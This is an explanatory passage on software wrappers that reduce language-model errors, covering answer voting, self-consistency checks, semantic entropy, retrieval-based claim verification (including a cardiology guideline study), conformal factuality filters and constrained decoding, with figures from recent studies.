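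Asking the model to repair a draft can achieve a little more than choosing among existing drafts. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) feeds the verifier's criticisms back to the model, which then writes new candidates, so the system can recover even when every first draft is wrong. The criticism changes the context, which changes the probabilities of what the model writes next. But criticism from the same model contains no facts that the model lacked.

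*Probe Before You Preach* (2026), on software that diagnoses pupils' mistakes in algebra, states the general limit in terms of information. Let $Z$ be the unknown fact, $X$ everything in the prompt, and $C$ any amount of text that a fixed model generates from $X$ and independent random numbers. The extra information that $C$ gives about $Z$ is then

$$I(Z;C\mid X)=0$$

The pupil's next answer can reveal more about the misconception, but further reasoning about the old answer can't. Reasoning is still useful for processing information already in the prompt, as when DeepSeek-R1 counted the Ds in DEEPSEEK.

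Retrieval and tools can overcome the limit because they change $X$. Once the leaflet is in the context, 1932 can become the most likely answer even if the model gave it almost no probability before. A calculator or a database lookup can do the same. The gain depends on whether the wrapper finds the right source and the model follows it.

### Limits on any filter

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient external filter can reliably block harmful content. This result concerns adversarial settings, not ordinary error.

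*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) contains a theorem that is more relevant to ordinary error. It concerns a detector that receives true statements one after another, can examine the model's output without limit, and must eventually settle on whether the model ever produces a falsehood. For most collections of possible truths, no detector can always succeed from true statements alone, because a claim missing from the examples may be false or may simply not have come up yet. If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, detection becomes possible for every countable collection, though the proof allows unlimited examples and computing time.

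The theorem therefore supports training verifiers on labelled mistakes as well as on correct text. It does not limit how useful an imperfect verifier can be. The verifier in the first example missed a fifth of the wrong drafts and still cut the error rate from 20% to 5%.

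## Asking several times and abstaining on disagreement

DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday could not all be right. A program could have detected this without having the correct date, by asking the question several times and comparing the answers. Random sampling makes this possible because an answer with nearly all the model's probability keeps coming back, while a guess among many options rarely repeats. Such a program can return the most common answer or abstain when the answers disagree.

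### Majority voting

Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting in 2022, under the name self-consistency, for problems that a model solves by writing out its working. The wrapper runs the same prompt several times, usually at a temperature of 0.7 to 1, ignores the working and counts the final answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in the original result, Google's PaLM model solved 56.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with one chain of working and 74.4% with a vote over 40.

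If an answer is a single token, a vote over many samples returns the most probable token, which greedy decoding finds in one run. Voting helps more when different chains of reasoning lead to the same answer. Suppose the most probable chain has a probability of 0.3 and ends in 12, while four others have a probability of 0.15 each and all end in 15. Greedy decoding may well follow the first chain, but 15 has a total probability of 0.6 and will win a large vote.

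A vote can pick the right answer even when most individual answers are wrong, as long as the wrong ones are spread out enough that none is as common as the right one. But if a wrong answer is the most probable, voting makes it more likely to be chosen. This happens on question B from the temperature example, where a single sample is right 20% of the time and a large vote almost never is.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found this effect on most of the hard science problems it gave to small models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites the shares as 56.6% of problems for one model and 65.7% for another. Voting can still raise average accuracy when it hurts most problems. For example, if it lowers the chance of success from 20% to 0% on three problems and raises it from 60% to 100% on two, average accuracy rises from 36% to 40%.

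### SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, checks one answer against other samples. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a version that can abstain:

1. The model answers once at temperature 0.
2. It answers the same prompt several more times at temperature 1.
3. A judge model compares each new answer with the first one.
4. The wrapper returns the first answer if at least half of the others support it, and abstains if not.

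Semantic entropy, from Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024), measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. The wrapper samples perhaps ten answers and groups those that mean the same thing, often using a model to judge whether two answers imply each other. It then calculates the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers, with the same formula that Graham and colleagues used for contradictions.

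Suppose ten answers about the Sydney Harbour Bridge form groups of 8, 1 and 1, and ten answers about a less famous bridge form groups of 4, 3 and 3. The entropies are

$$-(0.8\ln 0.8+0.1\ln 0.1+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.64$$

$$-(0.4\ln 0.4+0.3\ln 0.3+0.3\ln 0.3)\approx 1.09$$

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. The table covers the case where the temperature-0 answer belongs to the largest group and the operator has set an entropy limit of 0.8.

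| Groups | Majority vote | SelfCheckGPT-style check | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1 | Returns the largest group's answer | 8 of 10 support it: answer | 0.64: answer |
| 4, 3, 3 | Returns the largest group's answer | 4 of 10 support it: abstain | 1.09: abstain |

The usual procedure for grouping answers can go wrong because it depends on the order in which it processes them and on noisy judgments of whether two answers match (Li and Du, 2026, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*). These problems matter more when there are few samples.

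When the answer is a number or a letter, a program can compare the answers directly. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, call the entropy of such answers "answer instability". They gave four models 130 mathematics, multiple-choice and formatting tasks, sampled each model five times per task at a temperature of 0.7, and took the majority answer. The majority answer was wrong in 9.5% of cases when all five samples agreed, and in 61.6% when they didn't. Abstaining on every disagreement would keep 81% of the answers and raise accuracy from 81% to 90.5%. It would remove 61 of the 101 errors, along with 38 right answers.

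### Two answers to 4,326 questions

Alongside their theorems on where such guesses come from, Kalai and colleagues test a very simple consistency check in their *Nature* article. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in two independent runs. The same model then saw the question with both answers and judged whether they were consistent. If they were, the system returned the first answer; otherwise it abstained.

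The article reports average scores, which imply the error rates. A penalty of 1 lowers the score for each wrong answer from 0 to −1 and changes nothing else, so the share of wrong answers is the average without the penalty minus the average with it. For Gemini without the check, this is 0.71 − 0.43 = 0.28, or 28%.

| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
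|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models, but only a third for Claude. Claude already declined about a third of the questions without the check, so it may have been withholding many of the guesses that the check would have caught. With the check, the models answered between 51% and 70% of the questions, and 13% of Gemini's remaining answers and 29% of Grok's were still wrong.

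On a leaderboard that reports only accuracy, the check lowers every model's score. GPT-5's falls from 49% to 42%, with no credit for the errors the check avoids on 30% of the questions. If wrong answers are penalized, the check raises GPT-5's score when the penalty is more than about a quarter of a point per wrong answer, and Gemini's when it is more than about half a point.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

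Kalai and colleagues repeated the experiment with the scoring rule written into each question. With no penalty, the prompt told the model never to abstain, and the wrapper had it choose the better of its two answers. This raised each model's accuracy by 1 or 2 points. With penalties of 1, 3 and 9, the wrapper abstained on inconsistent answers as before, and every model scored higher with the check than without it. A developer who cares only about scores would therefore have a reason to adopt the check under all four rules.

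The table compares the effect of stating the penalty with that of comparing two answers, using average scores with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Neither | Penalty stated | Two answers compared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

For Grok and Claude, adding one instruction helped about as much as asking for a second answer and comparing the two. For every model except Gemini, using both methods together gained much less than the sum of their separate gains, presumably because both withhold many of the same uncertain answers.

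A stated penalty can also make a model abstain more without making it respond to the stakes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt gave 75% credit for abstaining, which sets the same 75% threshold for answering as a penalty of 3. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points.

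The models had evidently reacted to the wording rather than the number. In a separate test, Moon supplied the probability that an answer was correct, and the models still barely responded to the threshold, so poor self-assessment can't be the whole explanation. The larger models in the *Nature* experiment did abstain more as the penalty rose, but not often enough.

A program can apply the threshold instead. In Moon's version, the model judges in a new conversation whether its answer is correct, and the program uses questions with known answers to convert the probability the model gives to "correct" into an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. The program withholds any answer whose estimate is not above the threshold, so a stricter threshold can never increase coverage. But the conversion did not transfer well. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to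 another, it did worse at the 75% threshold than adding the "I abstain" line.

### Errors that repeat

A consistency check can't detect errors the model repeats consistently. If a false answer has a probability of 0.5, the chance that five samples all give it is about 3%. If the probability is 0.97, the chance is about 86%. At temperature 0, nearly every answer passes, including a pure guess. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness".

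Models differ greatly in how often they repeat the same wrong answer. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three small open models on questions about financial reports, resampling each answer eight times. Qwen3-8B gave the same wrong answer every time on 19% of the questions, Gemma-2-9B on 14% and Llama-3.1-8B on 5%. Overall, 40% of Llama's answers were wrong, compared with 30% of Qwen's. But if a wrapper accepted only unanimous answers, about 14% of Llama's accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 23% of Qwen's. The wrapper would also accept far fewer answers from Llama, which was unanimous on only 36% of the questions, while Qwen was unanimous on 82%.

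Post-training may make the problem worse. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five open models before and after post-training, using 22,267 factual questions. They counted a wrong answer as highly confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. Such errors were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training, making up 2.5% to 9.3% of all answers. When the researchers sampled each of these questions ten more times at a temperature of 0.7, 68.4% of the errors came back unchanged.

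Huang and colleagues also measured how well semantic entropy separates right answers from wrong ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score fell from 0.78 before post-training to 0.51 after it. However, *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports about 0.82 for a small post-trained Llama model, so not every post-trained model shows this loss.

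Reasoning before answering can reduce a model's errors while making the remaining ones harder to catch by comparing answers. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on and off, keeping the weights the same, and sampled eight answers to each of 1,171 problems. For problems with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi measured the chance that two of those answers, picked at random, were identical. Thinking raised this chance in all ten comparisons of models and problem sets, for example from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on one mathematics set. But it also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average.

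Some stable errors disappear when the prompt changes. Instead of abstaining, Arana and colleagues asked again with an instruction to reason step by step. Doing this only for unstable answers raised accuracy to 92.3%, exactly the result of correcting every unstable error and none of the 40 stable ones. Doing it for every prompt raised accuracy to 100%. That is surprisingly high for this mix of models and tasks, but many of the stable errors probably occurred because the models hadn't written out their reasoning, not because they lacked knowledge.

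Token probabilities can also help when all the samples agree. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on seven sets of tasks. Depending on the set, 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations had all ten answers in one meaning group, so their semantic entropy was 0. Among questions with zero semantic entropy, a score based on token probabilities was typically higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of the seven sets. But the two groups' scores overlapped a lot, with 21% to 56% of the hallucinations scoring below the median correct answer.

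The 99% figure probably overstates how often the model repeated the same error. It came from summaries of financial texts, which Pawar and colleagues grouped by the similarity of their embeddings. Two summaries of the same text can have almost identical embeddings even if they give different figures. With GPT-5.4, ordinary semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 on these summaries. A version that used the degree of similarity instead of grouping answers reached 0.75, but it did no better than chance with GPT-4.1-mini, so it isn't a dependable remedy.

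### Which temperature gives the best signal

A higher temperature produces more disagreement, which helps only if wrong answers start to vary more than right ones. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model answers one question falsely with probability 0.97 and another correctly with probability 0.999, and that each question has only one alternative answer. Two samples will disagree 6% of the time on the first question and 0.2% on the second. At temperature 2, they will disagree 25% and 6% of the time. The wrapper is then more likely to catch the error, but it will also withhold more right answers.

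Experiments have not found a single best temperature. Pawar and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2 and tested a trained detector that combined token probabilities with differences in meaning. On ambiguous questions, its AUROC peaked at 0.70 at a temperature of 0.5 and fell to 0.46 at 1.2. On questions that required combining several facts, it rose from 0.63 to 0.71 between the same two temperatures. Ambiguous questions can have several correct answers, so some of the extra disagreement on them would not have been a sign of error.

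In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 improved SelfCheckGPT's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.87 and left semantic entropy's almost unchanged. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) found that temperatures of 0.8 to 1 worked best for models that answer questions about images. A temperature near 1 therefore seems a reasonable starting point. Several commercial models now require or recommend this setting, so their users still get the variation that these checks need.

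### What the extra calls cost

Every additional sample costs about as much as the first. The check in the *Nature* article takes three calls per question instead of one, including the call that compares the answers. The experiment cost $2,778.56, or roughly 3 cents for each combination of question, model and prompt version. That is cheap for a legal query but expensive for a service that answers millions of simple questions.

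More samples bring diminishing returns. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, detection improved little beyond 15 samples. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that the gains from voting level off early in newer models, and that accuracy sometimes falls with many samples. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), even a vote over three samples lowered accuracy, by 0.2 points on one test and 2.5 on another, while roughly tripling the cost.

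Repeated samples can be more useful for deciding when to abstain than for voting on an answer. Mehta compared the two uses with agents that searched for documents. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, though the agents then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions.

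An operator can also save money by limiting the extra work to doubtful cases. In the experiment by Arana and colleagues, asking again only after a disagreement used 22% fewer tokens than asking again every time, but it missed all the stable errors. *FROST* (Bharati, Shabbir and Gao, 2026) takes one answer from a large model and generates the varied samples with a smaller one. The paper reports accuracy similar to majority voting at 28% lower cost. On adversarial questions, some of them unanswerable, the system abstained 34% of the time, compared with 8% for ordinary step-by-step prompting.

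## Checking claims against sources

If the museum guide gives 1930 as the bridge's opening year on every run, comparing its answers will never expose the mistake, but a leaflet with the right year will. Wrappers that use documents this way typically work in five steps, and each step can fail:

1. A search program retrieves passages that seem relevant to the question. It may miss the passage that contains the answer, or return an outdated one.
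2. The model drafts an answer with the passages in its context. It may misread or ignore them, and in Roig's tests even the best models fabricated some details despite having the documents.
3. A model splits the draft into separate claims. A claim such as "It opened in 1932" may lose its subject and then match a passage about some other bridge.
4. A verifier compares each claim with the passages and decides whether they support it, contradict it or do neither. It can pass a false claim or reject a true one.
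5. The wrapper rewrites or deletes the claims that fail, or abstains. Rewriting can add new errors, and deletion can remove the part that answered the question.

### Retrieval on its own

A good source helps a great deal even if nobody checks the draft afterwards. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers using retrieved text. Small Qwen3 models answered four sets of questions with and without a reference text, and the reference improved their answers on all four. With a reference, a 4-billion-parameter model was comparable to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing short biographies of little-known people.

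In that experiment, the researchers supplied a suitable text for every question, as a perfect search would. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, instead let OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna search Wikipedia up to three times before answering. Depending on the question set, 15% to 35% of its answers still contained at least one unsupported claim. These percentages only approximate the error rates, because an unsupported claim can be true and GPT-6 Luna itself judged whether claims were supported.

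### The cardiology study

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (November 2026) report an unusually detailed test of claim-level checking. They prepared 160 questions on four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC). One hundred described patients based on published case reports, and 60 were about specific facts such as thresholds.

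GPT-5.4 answered each question in six or seven sentences without seeing the guidelines, so that its errors would appear naturally. GPT-4.1-mini, a much cheaper model, split the answer into claims, compared each one with five passages from a hand-checked copy of the guidelines, and marked it as supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the answer to fix any refuted claims, and the new version was checked the same way, for up to three rounds of correction. The pipeline skipped claims about the individual patient because a general guideline can't confirm them, so it didn't test whether GPT-5.4 had drawn the right conclusion for that patient.

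Masimov and colleagues tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each one three times, which produced 1,920 final answers. On the first pass, the verifier refuted 606 claims, including repeats, and the researchers audited all of them by hand.

| What the audit found | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: the claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| Verifier error: the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
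| The claim is correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

So fewer than half of the refutations were correct. The share rises to 53% if claims from a different version of the guideline also count as errors, which seems fair for questions about current practice.

At the end, 32 of the 1,920 answers (1.7%) still contained claims that the verifier refuted and that were actually false. Masimov and colleagues call this a roughly tenfold reduction, but they are comparing 284 claims with 32 answers. Those 32 answers contained 49 such claims, so the number of known false claims fell by a factor of about six.

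Correction introduced 17 of the 49 errors, or 35%. When the verifier refutes a claim by mistake, the rewriting model tries to fix a problem that doesn't exist and may make the claim worse. After grouping repeats, the researchers found 75 distinct claims that the verifier had refuted by mistake. Rewriting turned 15 of them into errors and weakened another 17. It worked better on real hallucinations, fully correcting 38 of 59.

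The search method made a modest difference. Refutations were correct 45% of the time with long passages and 51% of the time with short passages from only the relevant section of the relevant guideline. The researchers knew which section each question came from, but an ordinary user might not.

### What the audit added

Most evaluations of such pipelines assume the verifier's verdicts are correct. Under that assumption, this pipeline would have detected 606 hallucinations, about twice the real number, and every claim it accepted would have counted as correct.

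A doctor reviewed 100 of the accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict and found five errors. The sample deliberately included claims that a second model had disputed. After correcting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. That would be about 452 missed errors among 14,274 accepted claims.

By this estimate, the verifier caught 284 errors in the first drafts and missed 452, a catch rate of only 39%, though the interval runs from about 23% to 75%. The missed errors average about one for every four answers. The headline figure of 1.7% counts only answers with errors that the verifier was still refuting, so the share with any error is probably much higher.

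The estimate also helps explain why so many refutations were mistaken. Only about 5% of the claims were wrong, so a verifier that refuted about 2% of the correct claims made roughly as many mistaken refutations as valid ones. The same effect appears in the rejection formula when nearly all drafts are right.

The missed errors were small. One answer gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, and another overstated the strength of a recommendation. Two thirds of the hallucinations the verifier caught also involved a changed number or a recommendation that was too strong or too weak. Only a tenth cited a part of the guideline for something it didn't contain. Masimov and colleagues suggest adding a check that compares numbers and recommendation wording directly, which they think would have caught four of the five errors the doctor found.

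One doctor, who is also a co-author, made all the audit's clinical judgments. The doctor reviewed the refuted claims that the audit had provisionally labelled as hallucinations, but apparently not those labelled as verifier errors. The review could therefore lower the count of hallucinations but not raise it, and the verifier may have been somewhat more accurate than the table suggests.

### Who should verify

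GPT-5.4 was the second judge in the cardiology study and saw the same passages as the first verifier. It confirmed 234 of the 284 hallucinations, but it also refuted 113 of the 235 claims that the first verifier had wrongly refuted. Requiring both models to refute a claim would have raised the share of correct refutations from 47% to 61%, but the pipeline would have lost 50 real detections.

Disagreement between the two was more useful as a warning sign. Among the accepted claims that the doctor reviewed, 3 of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89. An operator with limited time for human review could start with the disputed claims.

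GPT-5.4 had also written the answers in that study, and a model may be poor at checking its own answers. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PROVE* with questions about medical images. Four models answered the questions, and each then checked every model's answers. The table gives the AUROC of the verifiers' risk scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model that answered | Verified by itself | Verified by GPT-5.4 |
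|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.801 | 0.801 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.648 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.645 | 0.799 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.642 | 0.836 |

Zhou and colleagues report that every model was worst at checking its own output. This is doubtful for GPT-5.4, which scored 0.801 on its own answers and 0.799 on Gemini's. GPT-5.4 was also the strongest verifier overall, so part of the improvement in the last column comes from using a better model, not just a different one. Verifier strength doesn't explain everything, though, because Gemini scored 0.735 on all four models' answers together and only 0.645 on its own, and Claude and Qwen showed the same pattern. Pooling answers from several models can itself raise the AUROC, so the true gap between a model's two scores may be smaller.

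One of their examples shows how self-checking can fail. The question was which side of a brain scan was abnormal. Three of the four models answered "right" because the lesion was on the right of the picture. But radiologists view scans as if facing the patient, so the lesion was on the patient's left. Asking again produces the same answer, because the model misreads the convention in the same way. One of PROVE's checks instead has the verifier describe the visible evidence without mentioning the original answer, and then compares that description with the answer.

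A verifier that has the source text doesn't need to be a large model. Chen and colleagues compared language models with a much smaller program, with 184 million parameters, trained only to judge whether one text supports another. It did about as well as gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, and used roughly a thirtieth of the computation per call. Among the language models, larger ones were not consistently better verifiers.

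### Asking a model to correct itself

In the simplest check, the wrapper gives the model its own answer, without any source, and prompts it to look for mistakes. Early reports of large gains made this method popular, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the gains depended on unfair comparisons.

In some of the earlier experiments, the software used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising, so the model kept its right answers and got extra attempts only at the wrong ones. With this method, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to revise, its accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell less, from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two.

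In another experiment, the request for revision contained instructions missing from the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. They also tested debates in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per problem, debate scored 83.0% on the school mathematics problems, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote.

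More recent models do better on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested self-correction at temperature 0 with models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. It worked best on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, where Claude Haiku's accuracy rose from 76% to 94%. On a difficult multiple-choice reasoning test, its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%.

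Reasoning models already check their answers, often at length, without a wrapper prompting them to. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that the text after a model's first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of its tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Most of these checks confirmed the answer. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's checks fixed five answers, all of which had only formatting problems. QwQ, another reasoning model, fixed none of its wrong answers and made three right ones wrong. These results cover checks made after the model has reached an answer, and corrections made earlier in its working may be more valuable.

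### Harmful flips

When a model reconsiders a correct answer, it may change it to a wrong one. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) calls this a harmful flip. Overall accuracy can stay about the same despite these flips if the model corrects a similar number of other answers. The table therefore shows corrections and harmful flips separately for two of the models in these studies, as shares of all questions. For Qwen3-4B, the share of corrections is the change in accuracy plus the share of harmful flips.

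| Task | Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 18.7% | 2.2% |
| School mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Common-sense questions | Qwen3-4B | 1.8% | 5.9% |

The good result in competition mathematics is weaker evidence for checking than it seems, because many of Qwen's first attempts had run into a limit of 4,096 tokens and the second call often just completed them. Doubling the limit without a second call raised accuracy from 59.0% to 76.0%, slightly more than the 75.5% from checking every answer, and used fewer tokens in total.

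A wrapper can reduce harmful flips by rechecking only the answers that seem to need it. Dip and colleagues trained a small model to predict which answers rechecking would fix, based on the attempt and signals such as whether the token limit had cut it off. On competition mathematics, the wrapper rechecked 48% of answers and reduced harmful flips from 2.2% to 1.0%, with accuracy at 76.3%.

Models often flip their answers partly because they tend to report a problem when asked to find one. *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science test, found that self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better across five models without "thinking". In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised something correct. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a better balance in mathematics, where a cue to reconsider fixed 50,574 wrong answers and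 spoiled 23,500 right ones. On crosswords, the same cue fixed 5,380 and spoiled 5,004.

A model should keep a right answer when someone only expresses doubt, but change a wrong one when it receives evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures these two abilities separately. As the title indicates, training a model not to give in can also make it less responsive to evidence. A prompt such as "review your answer" expresses doubt without providing evidence, whereas a wrapper that retrieves a passage gives the model a reason to change its answer.

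Developers can also train a model to check itself, but this changes the model's weights, so it isn't a wrapper. In *Do I Really Know?*, such training cut Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers on trivia questions from 22.0% to 9.7%, while right answers fell from 77.0% to 74.3%. For this model, a wrapper that abstained when repeated samples disagreed did nearly as well, with 11.3% wrong and 74.0% right.

### Guarantees for filtered claims

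None of these checks lets an operator predict how many errors will remain. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) proposed a filter that does. It scores each claim in an answer and deletes those at or below a threshold. The threshold comes from a calibration set, which consists of answers in which someone has already marked every claim as true or false.

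For each calibration answer $i$, let $V_i$ be the highest score that any of its false claims received. The operator chooses an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, sorts the $n$ values of $V_i$ from lowest to highest, and uses the value in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new answer, the filter then satisfies

$$P(\text{every remaining claim is true})\ge 1-\alpha$$

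With 19 calibration answers and an $\alpha$ of 10%, $k$ is 18. If the new answer comes from the same source as the calibration answers, its $V$ is equally likely to fall in any of 20 positions among theirs. In 18 of those 20 positions, or 90%, its $V$ is no higher than the threshold, so the filter deletes every false claim.

The proof holds even if the scores are useless. In that case the filter meets its target by deleting almost every claim, because an answer with no claims left counts as correct. In Mohri and Hashimoto's first tests, with GPT-4, the filter raised the share of fully correct biographies from 30% to 80% while keeping most of the claims.

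Later results have been less favorable. Rehman and Yeh applied such a filter to GPT-6 Luna's searches. The table shows their results on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries.

| Target | Questions still answered | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| 80% | 79% | 63% | 78% |
| 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% |
| 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% |

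The answers that users receive fall short of every target, because empty answers count as successes under the guarantee. At the 95% target, of every 100 questions, about 83 get no answer, 15 get a fully supported answer and 2 get an answer with an unsupported claim. Fewer answers were lost on an easier set of trivia questions, where 51% still got an answer at the same target.

Two features of the experiment probably made the losses worse. With only 30 calibration answers, a 95% target sets the threshold at the highest score of any false claim in the calibration set, so one high-scoring mistake can make the filter remove most of the text from every later answer. The scores also measured how closely a claim resembled the retrieved passages. "The bridge opened in 1930" presumably resembles the leaflet almost as closely as the same sentence with the correct date, so it would be hard to filter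 out the false claim without also losing the true one.

The guarantee fails if new answers differ from the calibration answers. Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from smaller open models. The share of fully factual answers could then fall below the target, especially in mathematics. An operator who switches to a new model would therefore need a new calibration set. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration set restored the share, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

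Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee is only an average over all questions. Filtered answers can meet a 90% guarantee overall but be much less reliable on obscure topics if they are more reliable on familiar ones. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that filtered answers were less reliable on subjects that probably appear rarely in the training data. They developed a version of the guarantee that also holds within groups chosen in advance, such as medical specialties.

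On medical questions with a 90% target, the original scores kept an average of 24% of the claims, and a better combination of scores kept 39%. Cherian and colleagues also let the target vary to keep most of the text. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% target removed nearly the whole reply. Lowering the target to 63% kept almost all of the reply, but with up to a 37% chance that it contained an error.

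## Written rules, format constraints and step-by-step tests

A filter for medical claims needs a source to compare them with, and still makes mistakes. Other requirements, such as the museum guide's two-sentence limit, concern only a text's form, so ordinary software can check them exactly.

Suppose the museum's shop uses a model to turn emailed orders into invoices. Each invoice must name a customer from the shop's list, give a price for each item and state the total. The shop can impose these rules at three points:

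- An instruction in the prompt makes a correct invoice more likely, but the model may ignore it.
- Constrained decoding acts before each draw and gives every token that would break the format a probability of zero.
- A test program reads the finished invoice and rejects it if it breaks a rule.

| Requirement | Prompt | Constrained decoding | Test program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total is a number | Likely | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
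| The customer is on the list | Likely | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| The total equals the sum of the prices | Likely | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| The customer is the one who placed the order | Likely | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Format rules usually describe which characters may come next, so they can't check a sum. A test program can check it, or the shop's software can calculate the total. But if Southgate School places an order and the invoice names Northgate School, which is also on the customer list, the invoice passes every test. To catch that error, the shop needs outside evidence, such as a record of which email address belongs to which customer.

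### How constrained decoding changes the answer

At each position, the software adds up the probabilities of the permitted tokens and divides each of them by the total, $Z_t$:

$$p_C(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})=\frac{p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{Z_t}$$

All other tokens get zero. This is the same rescaling as in top-k sampling, except that the format decides which tokens stay.

Suppose the model begins the customer's name with "North" 60% of the time and "South" 40% of the time. It always writes "gate" after "South". After "North", it writes "field" 90% of the time and "gate" 10% of the time, but the list has no Northfield School.

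| Customer on the invoice | No constraint | Constrained decoding | Reject and retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southgate School (correct) | 40% | 40% | 87% |
| Northgate School (wrong) | 6% | 60% | 13% |
| Northfield School (not on the list) | 54% | 0% | 0% |

Constrained decoding leaves the probability of "North" at 60% because it is a permitted start, and "gate" is then the only permitted continuation. A test program that rejects whole invoices keeps the original odds between the two valid names but needs about 2.2 attempts per invoice. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes methods that approximate those odds with fewer retries.

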